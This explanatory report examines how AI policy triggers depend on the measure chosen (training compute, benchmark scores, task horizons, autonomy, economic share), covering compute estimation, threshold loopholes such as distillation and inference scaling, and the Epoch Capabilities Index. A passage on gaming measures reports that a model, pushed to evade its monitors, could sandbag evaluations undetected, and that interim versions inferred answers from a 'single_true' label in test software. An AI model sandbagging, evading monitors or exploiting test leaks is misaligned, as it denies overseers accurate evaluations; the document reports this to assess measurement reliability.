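# How the choice of capability measure (compute, benchmarks, task length, autonomy or economic share) changes when AI policies take effect

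## What a capability threshold is and what it sets off

A capability threshold is a line set in a law or in a company's safety policy. When an AI system or its developer crosses that line, the developer has to take steps such as reporting to a government, running extra tests, tightening security or, sometimes, delaying a release. The same system can be above one threshold and below another. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI treated its reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires safeguards under the company's safety policy. Yet training GPT-5 probably took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the level at which a US executive order, by then rescinded, had required developers to report to the government. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute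 than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took fewer.

### The parts of a trigger

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California's governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should approach the most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as the computation used to train a model, with a set value, and whoever exceeds that value gets more regulatory scrutiny. Such rules are common in other fields. US labor law exempts firms with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from some record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve watches banks more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets. Thresholds are crude because they change the rules abruptly while most risks rise gradually, and because lawmakers have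 to base them on something measurable, whether or not the danger itself can be measured.

A trigger consists of a yardstick (the quantity measured), a cutoff (the value set for it), and the duty that follows. How a trigger works also depends on who measures the model and at what point in its life. AI policies differ on these at least as much as on the cutoff.

Bommasani and colleagues group possible measures into four families: properties of the developer (such as its head count), the cost of development, properties of the model (such as its score on a hacking test) and its impact (such as how many people use it). They advise lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the rule's purpose. Test results suit a rule against misuse, and a count of users suits a rule about large-scale disruption. Company size is a standard measure in other industries but works badly for AI. A head-count rule could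 miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model, and would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

Whether a model crosses a cutoff can depend on how it is measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. OpenAI's indicative cutoff is 80 percent, the score of a consensus of experts. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused many of the questions, as it was trained to do. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent.

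Developers usually measure their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York as a warning that when regulated companies decide alone whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not. Under a company's own policy, the developer sets the cutoff, runs most of the tests and judges the result, though outside specialists often run tests too. For example, SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra's skills in biology and hacking.

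The timing of a measurement matters because a duty it triggers can only affect what happens afterward. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused, once new safety and security requirements were in place. *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical level, and OpenAI released it two days later. If the company had measured Astra only at release, the result could have affected the launch but not any earlier decisions.

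Duties range from light to heavy. The US order called for reports. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all of the model's use of software tools inside the company, and opened access to a limited set of organizations first. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes, such rules set out what developers must do as capability rises but barely cover which downstream users may obtain it.

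### Entry thresholds and action thresholds

An entry threshold decides which models or developers a rule covers. An action threshold decides what a covered developer must do next, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. The EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is an entry threshold. OpenAI's Critical level is an action threshold because it applies to a company that has already bound itself to a policy and calls for protections against one particular danger.

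A measure can work well for one of these purposes and be nearly useless for the other. An entry threshold has to work for every developer, including those who would rather stay outside the rule and those who have not built anything yet, so it needs a measure that is easy to obtain and available early. Training compute meets both requirements because developers estimate it for their own budgets before training starts. A hacking test has to wait for a finished or nearly finished model, and testing every model just to learn which ones deserve a closer look would be a poor use of scarce experts. Bommasani and colleagues add that it would be unfair and impractical for a law to require careful handling of training data from a developer who finds out only after deployment that the law applies.

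Compute is hard to use as an action threshold because it gives one number for the whole model, and that number does not show whether the model needs protection against hackers, would-be poisoners or neither. An action threshold may have to distinguish between capabilities, as OpenAI's releases of November 17, 2026 show. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol alike on cybersecurity and biology, but only Astra reached High on AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. A single compute total could not have produced that pattern of ratings.

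Academics and industry largely agree on a limited role for compute. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also accepts compute only as a filter and reports that most company policies tie further action to specific capabilities. The Forum's members have a stake in which rules bind them, so their agreement counts for less than that of Bommasani and colleagues. *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps compute as a pre-screen, but adds that compute cannot govern what happens after a model is trained.

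### The yardsticks

Seven quantities appear in policies or in proposals for them.

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.
- Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. Without the adjustment, the same number of operations buys a better model each year.
- Benchmark scores are results on fixed sets of test problems. A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fits one capability score to the results on many benchmarks.
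- Task horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent has a predicted success rate of, usually, 50 or 80 percent. An agent is a model that works through many steps with software tools.
- An autonomy threshold puts the cutoff in words, as a job or function that a system can carry out without human help. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is partly of this type.
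- An acceleration threshold asks how much faster AI progress runs because AI does the research.
- Economic share is the fraction of paid work, counted in tasks, hours or wages, that AI can do or does.

Of these, task horizon is probably the easiest to misread. The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR keeps updated. It gives GPT-5 a 50 percent horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning METR predicts that GPT-5 will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long. The horizon does not measure how long GPT-5 can run before it stops or goes wrong. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their running time is usually much shorter than the horizon.

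METR gives three reasons why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the people whose times set the scale had little background in each task, like new hires, and an experienced employee gets more done in a day. Second, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Third, the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored that way.

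Task length measures how hard a task the system can finish, autonomy measures whether it needs human help, and economic share measures how much of the work machines do. These measures can give different results within one company. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its AI agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do. Taken at face value, that gives the agents a large share of the work, three quarters of the combined total. It doesn't show whether they could run a research project with nobody directing them. That same week, OpenAI published Astra's result on a set of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78 percent, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in self-improvement.

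Some definitions combine measures. OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). This definition includes both autonomy and economic share, and a system could satisfy one without the other. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has achieved AGI but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. A policy trigger needs someone responsible for measuring whether a system qualifies, even if leaving that judgment to users may be enough for a product launch.

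### Five tests for a yardstick

Capability measures differ in how closely they track possible harm. The most direct measure would be risk itself. Aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum argues that frontier AI has no such history yet, so policies use proxies, some of which track harm more closely than others. Compute tracks it loosely. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models let developers cut the compute used in the main training phase about tenfold without losing performance. A test of laboratory troubleshooting tracks harm much more closely, though even a good one doesn't account for who will use the model and under what conditions.

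Capability measures differ in how early their values can be known. Compute is known roughly before training. Test scores require a model to test, and a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks once the model is available. User numbers and economic share can be measured only after deployment. Earlier measures tend to be less closely tied to harm, since the best evidence of a system's effects in the world comes from observing its use.

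Measures also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Other experts can repeat a capability test if the developer gives them access to the model, but compute is harder to confirm without access to the data center. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would raise the figure for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, above the old American threshold. GPT-5's total is even less certain, and only OpenAI could confirm whether either model crossed the threshold.

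A capability measure also has to work when people or models have a reason to cheat. A developer can stay under a compute cutoff by, for example, fine-tuning an existing smaller model, one of four techniques that *Beyond Training* lists from earlier work. A model or its developer can also deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Tests can also leak information about their answers. In one protein-binding exercise, interim versions of Astra worked out how many of the five candidates were right from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the exercise.

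The last test of a measure is how soon it goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months. At that pace, a cutoff set level with the largest models is one-sixteenth of their compute two years later, and it catches many developers it was not meant to cover. Benchmarks go out of date through saturation, when a test becomes too easy to tell strong systems apart. For this reason, OpenAI has dropped the two hacking tests it used to assess High capability, and METR warns that its time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours with its present tasks. Sometimes the measure itself becomes less relevant, even if the cutoff is fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pre-training compute, which early rules counted. Developers now get more of their gains from later training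 and from extra computation while the model runs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want laws to allow regulators to replace the measure as well as update the cutoff.

### False alarms and misses

A threshold can produce false alarms, which trigger duties for systems that pose little danger, and misses, which leave dangerous systems with too little scrutiny or none. Brundage and colleagues, who propose outside audits of the leading AI companies, expect any threshold to produce some of both errors and note that people differ over which they would rather tolerate.

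Lowering the cutoff means fewer misses but more false alarms. To reduce both, a policy needs better information, such as a second measure. A model trained on specialized biological data might be dangerous in that field and still do poorly on general benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular dangers, with a system covered if it crosses any one of them. This would catch more dangerous systems but add some false alarms. To deal with false alarms, they suggest regulators with enough technical knowledge to grant quick exemptions.

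How much harm a false alarm or a miss does depends on the duty the threshold triggers. If developers only have to fill in a form, a false alarm wastes an afternoon, so the threshold can be set low. If they have to hold back a product for months, they will dispute even small differences in the measurement. Misses do the most damage at the entry threshold, because a model that never comes under the rule may never face the tests on which the action thresholds depend. This is a reason for an entry threshold that covers many developers but places only light duties on them.

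Companies face the same choice when the evidence is mixed. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative cutoffs on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, but two of those three may be saturated. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and acknowledged that studies of how much it helps people in a laboratory might change that conclusion.

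## Training compute: how it is counted, which models it catches and how it is avoided

The EU's threshold and the rescinded American one both use training compute, and part of its appeal is that a developer can estimate it with a short multiplication. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the computers do about six operations for every parameter and every token. Two of the six go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameter so that later predictions improve. The total is therefore

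C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters at work on each token (the "active" parameters) and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching the figure in Epoch AI's database. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

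The other method is to count chip time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so this method also needs an estimate of the share of time they spent computing. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of the Commission's worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the formula. A model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's newer H100 comes to 6.5 × 10²³.

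Active parameters matter because many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network, a design called a mixture of experts. According to the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*, two strong Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, have 37 billion and 30 billion active parameters. Their developers trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's cutoff. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy said whether to count every expert or only the active ones, and recommended counting them all. A tally of the operations actually performed already covers every expert, because it includes each token's operations whichever experts process it. Multiplying the tokens by the total number of parameters would inflate the result many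 times over.

### What goes into the total

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds no agreed standard for which computations to include. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out test runs and everything done to the model afterward. The EU's law counts more, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model writes).

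Leaving out experiments can reverse how models rank by compute. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

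Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent more compute, though it added 14 percent in the largest language-model case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that counted fine-tuning would require constant re-measurement.

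Their second reason is weaker now because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems many times, and whatever led to the successful attempts is strengthened. Until about September 2024, Epoch AI says, most developers used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for all later training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made the later phase much more worthwhile. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, a phase that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would then miss half the total. Epoch AI did not expect growth that fast to last much beyond a year.

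Whether a model trained on synthetic data crosses a compute cutoff can depend on which operations the rule counts. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes about 5 × 10²² operations. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10²³, because each token requires two operations per parameter. The small model's total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ only if the rule also counts the training of Llama itself, which brings the total to nearly 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI raises what "training compute" means in such cases as an open question.

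### How many models are over the line

At the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and none was known to have exceeded 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI data cited in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Epoch AI's current list has 33 models above 10²⁵ and 22 more that it cannot rule out, but it only covers models up to mid-2025.

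Many of the estimates behind the list are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision, and none of those nine models comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For eight models it gives no figure, only reasons to think they belong on the list. Estimates of the same model can also differ widely. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 used 100 to 200 times less compute than GPT-4.5, which would mean 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. That range is above the American threshold, but Epoch AI's own figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, is below it.

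Few known models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Claude Opus 4 may also exceed 10²⁶, but Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so someone has very probably trained a larger model since then.

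Outsiders can only guess at the size of the leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and xAI's Grok 5. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of forum comments, Nesov put Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters before its release and expected tens of trillions for models like Gemini 4. Even if these guesses are right, they don't show whether the models exceed a compute threshold, because they are total parameter counts and the formula needs active parameters and a token count.

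Forecasts show the number of models above compute thresholds rising steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a pessimistic scenario for AI investment, 80 in an optimistic one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts cover only notable models and treat a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator who counted each variant separately would have more to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) divided the world's expected stock of AI chips among training runs of different sizes, and forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

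A few companies could produce most of these models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A company with one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. GPT-4's training used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

A cutoff that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models small. Kumar and Manning find that about 15 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest model, and about 7 within a factor of three. These numbers stay roughly level over time, though with wide uncertainty. Hooker proposes a similar cutoff, set at a percentile of each year's new models. Either would keep a regulator's workload steady, but the cutoff would rise every year whether or not the models beneath it had become safe. A level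 of biology skill that is dangerous in 2026 would still be dangerous in 2028, when models that have it may be far below the cutoff.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute only for the first step of regulation. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tends to mean more capability, which tends to mean more risk. These links are all imprecise, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore argue that crude measures should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that more demanding duties should depend on better measures.

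They argue that compute works better than the alternatives for that first step. A developer can keep a benchmark score low without making its product much worse, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks spending. At the rental prices they assume, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high enough cutoff exempts universities and small firms. Because the compute figure is available early, a duty can also start early. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to pre-training.

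Outsiders can, in principle, check compute too. A company that rents out chips knows how many hours each customer used, without seeing the model or the data. This check is less reliable when a developer spreads training over many sites. The policy writer Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that proposed identity checks on data-center customers would apply only above a compute threshold. A developer could stay under that threshold at every site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries.

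### How efficiency weakens the link

Critics mainly question the link between compute and capability. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball calls thresholds a poor tool for policymakers, and Hooker concludes that thresholds as governments have written them are likely to fail. She shows that on a public leaderboard of open models, the best score from a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which is more than twenty times larger.

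This is weaker evidence against compute than it looks, because it compares model sizes, and a model with a tenth of the parameters takes just as much compute to train on ten times the text. Hooker has better evidence from methods that add capability with almost no extra training compute, such as letting a model look things up, reason step by step or choose the best of several answers. She cites research estimating that some of these methods improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. Heim and Koessler accept this range and want governments to consider it when they set the cutoff. They also want testers to apply such methods before they judge a model.

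Hooker also objects that nobody has justified the particular cutoffs. The American order set a separate cutoff of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, soon used six times that amount, and Hooker saw no sign that models near that cutoff were riskier than earlier ones. A developer could avoid the lower cutoff by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set.

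Improvements in training algorithms are the main reason a fixed compute cutoff goes out of date. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about tenfold in thirty months. At this rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations to train when the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 would need only about 10²⁴ in December 2026, and the Act would no longer presume that it poses systemic risk. The estimate is a few years old and predates reasoning models, which brought a further large saving in compute.

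GPT-5 is the clearest case of that saving. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ operations if the trend had held, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains why with an example in round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in later training, new reinforcement-learning methods could match its performance with the same $2 million on top of only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could in theory have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6.

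This counts against one popular defense of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still current, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI finds that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the very largest training runs were growing much faster. Some of the larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

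Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role they give compute. This answers the objection about false alarms, since a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to go through some tests, but it does much less to address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The disagreement therefore depends on how soon dangerous capabilities appear in models trained with little compute, and the evidence on that favors Hooker. Epoch AI says in its review of 2025 that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026.

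Efficiency gains also make it hard to say whether a cutoff should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given capability takes less compute each year. Falling costs are a reason to raise it, since more small developers cross it each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its cutoff to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Of the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would stay above that cutoff, while GPT-4.5 would drop below it.

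### Four ways to stay under

The improvements described so far come from ordinary progress, but a developer might also deliberately raise a model's capability while keeping its official compute total below the cutoff. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing with the American order and the EU's law in mind, describe four techniques for doing this and propose a fix for each.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer who wants to improve a model just under the threshold can give it a large amount of additional training and treat this as fine-tuning, which the American order did not clearly count. Training a better model from scratch would cross the threshold. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because one website alone hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it adds up to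 more than 15 percent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from scaling laws. Errors vary by about 1 percent between otherwise similar training runs, so only an improvement of about 2 percent is clearly real, and that takes 14.4 percent more compute. Under their rule, a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of training and another 1.4 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning would exceed the American threshold.

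Reinforcement learning has made the 15 percent threshold less effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, adding $2 million of later training to $20 million of pre-training improves a model as much as an extra $180 million of pre-training would. The rule would ignore the later training because it is only 10 percent of the original. The EU avoids this problem by adding up all training compute, but that requires more paperwork.

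A developer can also use model expansion, which means adding untrained parameters to a finished model and training the larger network. This takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch. The EU's cumulative count probably includes both rounds of training, but the saving can still keep the total under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to half the usual one, or to a fifth to be cautious, which in the EU would be 5 × 10²⁴ or 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

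A developer can make a model more capable without further training by using more inference compute, which is the computation a finished model does when it answers a request. The model can reason for longer, or try many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. *Beyond Training* points out that neither the American order nor the EU's law mentions inference.

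One proposed fix is to count the extra inference as additional training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally use about 10¹¹ operations per request. If the developer runs it at 10¹⁴ instead, a thousand times more, the regulator would multiply its training compute by 100 and treat it as a 10²⁶ model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that whether a model exceeds the cutoff would then no longer depend on the model alone. The same model would be under the cutoff for one customer and over it for another, so a regulator would have to know how each of them runs it.

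Pistillo and Villalobos think this loophole may be less of a problem than it seems, because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every request. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* adds that gains from inference level off until researchers find ways to use more of it, so a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. Neither limit does much to stop someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for one flaw in a piece of software.

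The remaining technique is to reuse an existing model as a teacher. In kickstarting, a new system learns from demonstrations by trained ones. In one experiment, the new system caught up with one trained from scratch in almost ten times fewer steps. Reincarnation starts a new round of reinforcement learning from an earlier system instead of from scratch. It saves a factor of 10 to 15 if the aim is to match the earlier system and 2 to 5 if the aim is to beat it.

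### Distillation

The most important kind of reuse for language models is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. A company could train a teacher above the cutoff, never release it, and sell only a smaller model that falls below. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and the other kinds of reuse reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, but their examples vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute for the same performance, while a model called MiniMA needed one-fiftieth as much compute as its teacher.

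They propose two fixes. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is over the cutoff, or could divide the cutoff by ten for any model that learned from another, which would make it 10²⁴ in the EU. Because the savings vary so much, a flat factor of ten would catch some weak students and miss some strong ones. Judging students by their teacher avoids this problem, and the European Commission has taken that approach. Its guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute for distillation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so a smaller version still falls under the rules for general-purpose models if the larger one did. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, adds that the EU can also classify a model by benchmarks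 and other indicators, so a strong student with a small compute total could still be covered.

A teacher model's training compute is easiest to count when one company owns both the teacher and the model that learns from it. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Its builders could not have added those models' compute to Orca's total, because OpenAI had not published it.

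## Benchmark scores: single tests, combined indices and rankings against the frontier

Orca's developers could not count the compute used to train its teacher models, but anyone with access to Orca can test it. A benchmark score measures the finished model, so it reflects capability gains whether they come from more compute, better data or a better teacher. A policy must still specify which result triggers a duty. It can set a threshold score on one test or on an index that combines many tests, or it can compare the model with the best models at the time.

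### A pass mark on one test

A pass mark is easy to explain and can be tied to one danger, like OpenAI's 80 percent cutoff on questions about biological weapons. But any single test works only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with questions of similar difficulty distinguishes well only between models near that level. A test with questions of very different difficulty covers a wider range, but it has few questions at each level, so its results are noisy.

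Models can also cross that range quickly. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A regulator with a pass mark of 50 percent would have had only months between a model far below it and one far above it. Part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the rankings much the same. Such corrections can therefore raise a model's score above a pass mark even if its ranking doesn't change.

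Scores also depend on the test software. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored from 74 to 80 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depending on the configuration. If the pass mark were 77 percent, whoever chose the settings could determine whether the model passed.

Refusals also complicate benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block some requests, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could count a blocked task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Either way, the score measures the model together with its safeguards. That is useful to a customer, but a policy that uses the score to decide whether a model needs safeguards should require testing without them.

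### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

A composite index avoids dependence on one test. The best-documented one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A simple average would have overrated models that took only easy tests, so they used a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

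The method gives each model an unknown capability, C, and each benchmark an unknown difficulty, D, and slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly the score rises as capability moves past that point.

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the original paper, the program started every model and benchmark at zero and adjusted them together until it could not reduce the errors any further. This works because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. If B did much better than A on test 2, B is probably the stronger model. If B also did badly on test 3, that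 test must be hard, and A would probably do even worse on it. The current index uses a Bayesian version of this fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central one. The index covers only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near 0 or 100 percent carry little information.

Different scores on two of Epoch AI's benchmarks can imply the same capability. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150, and so does a score of 59 percent on WeirdML. If one model's results on the two tests implied different values, the fitted capability would fall between them.

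The formula also shows how a test saturates. A model at 162 should score about 97 percent on ARC-AGI and a model at 169 about 99 percent, so the test barely separates them. ECI can still separate them if harder tests are added to the index and enough models take both the old tests and the new ones. The fit is least certain for the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of those tests because few models have done well on them yet.

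### What one point means

Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference between them. The predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added 100 to every C and every D, or if it doubled every C and D and halved every slope. The data therefore don't determine where zero lies or how large a point is, so someone has to choose both.

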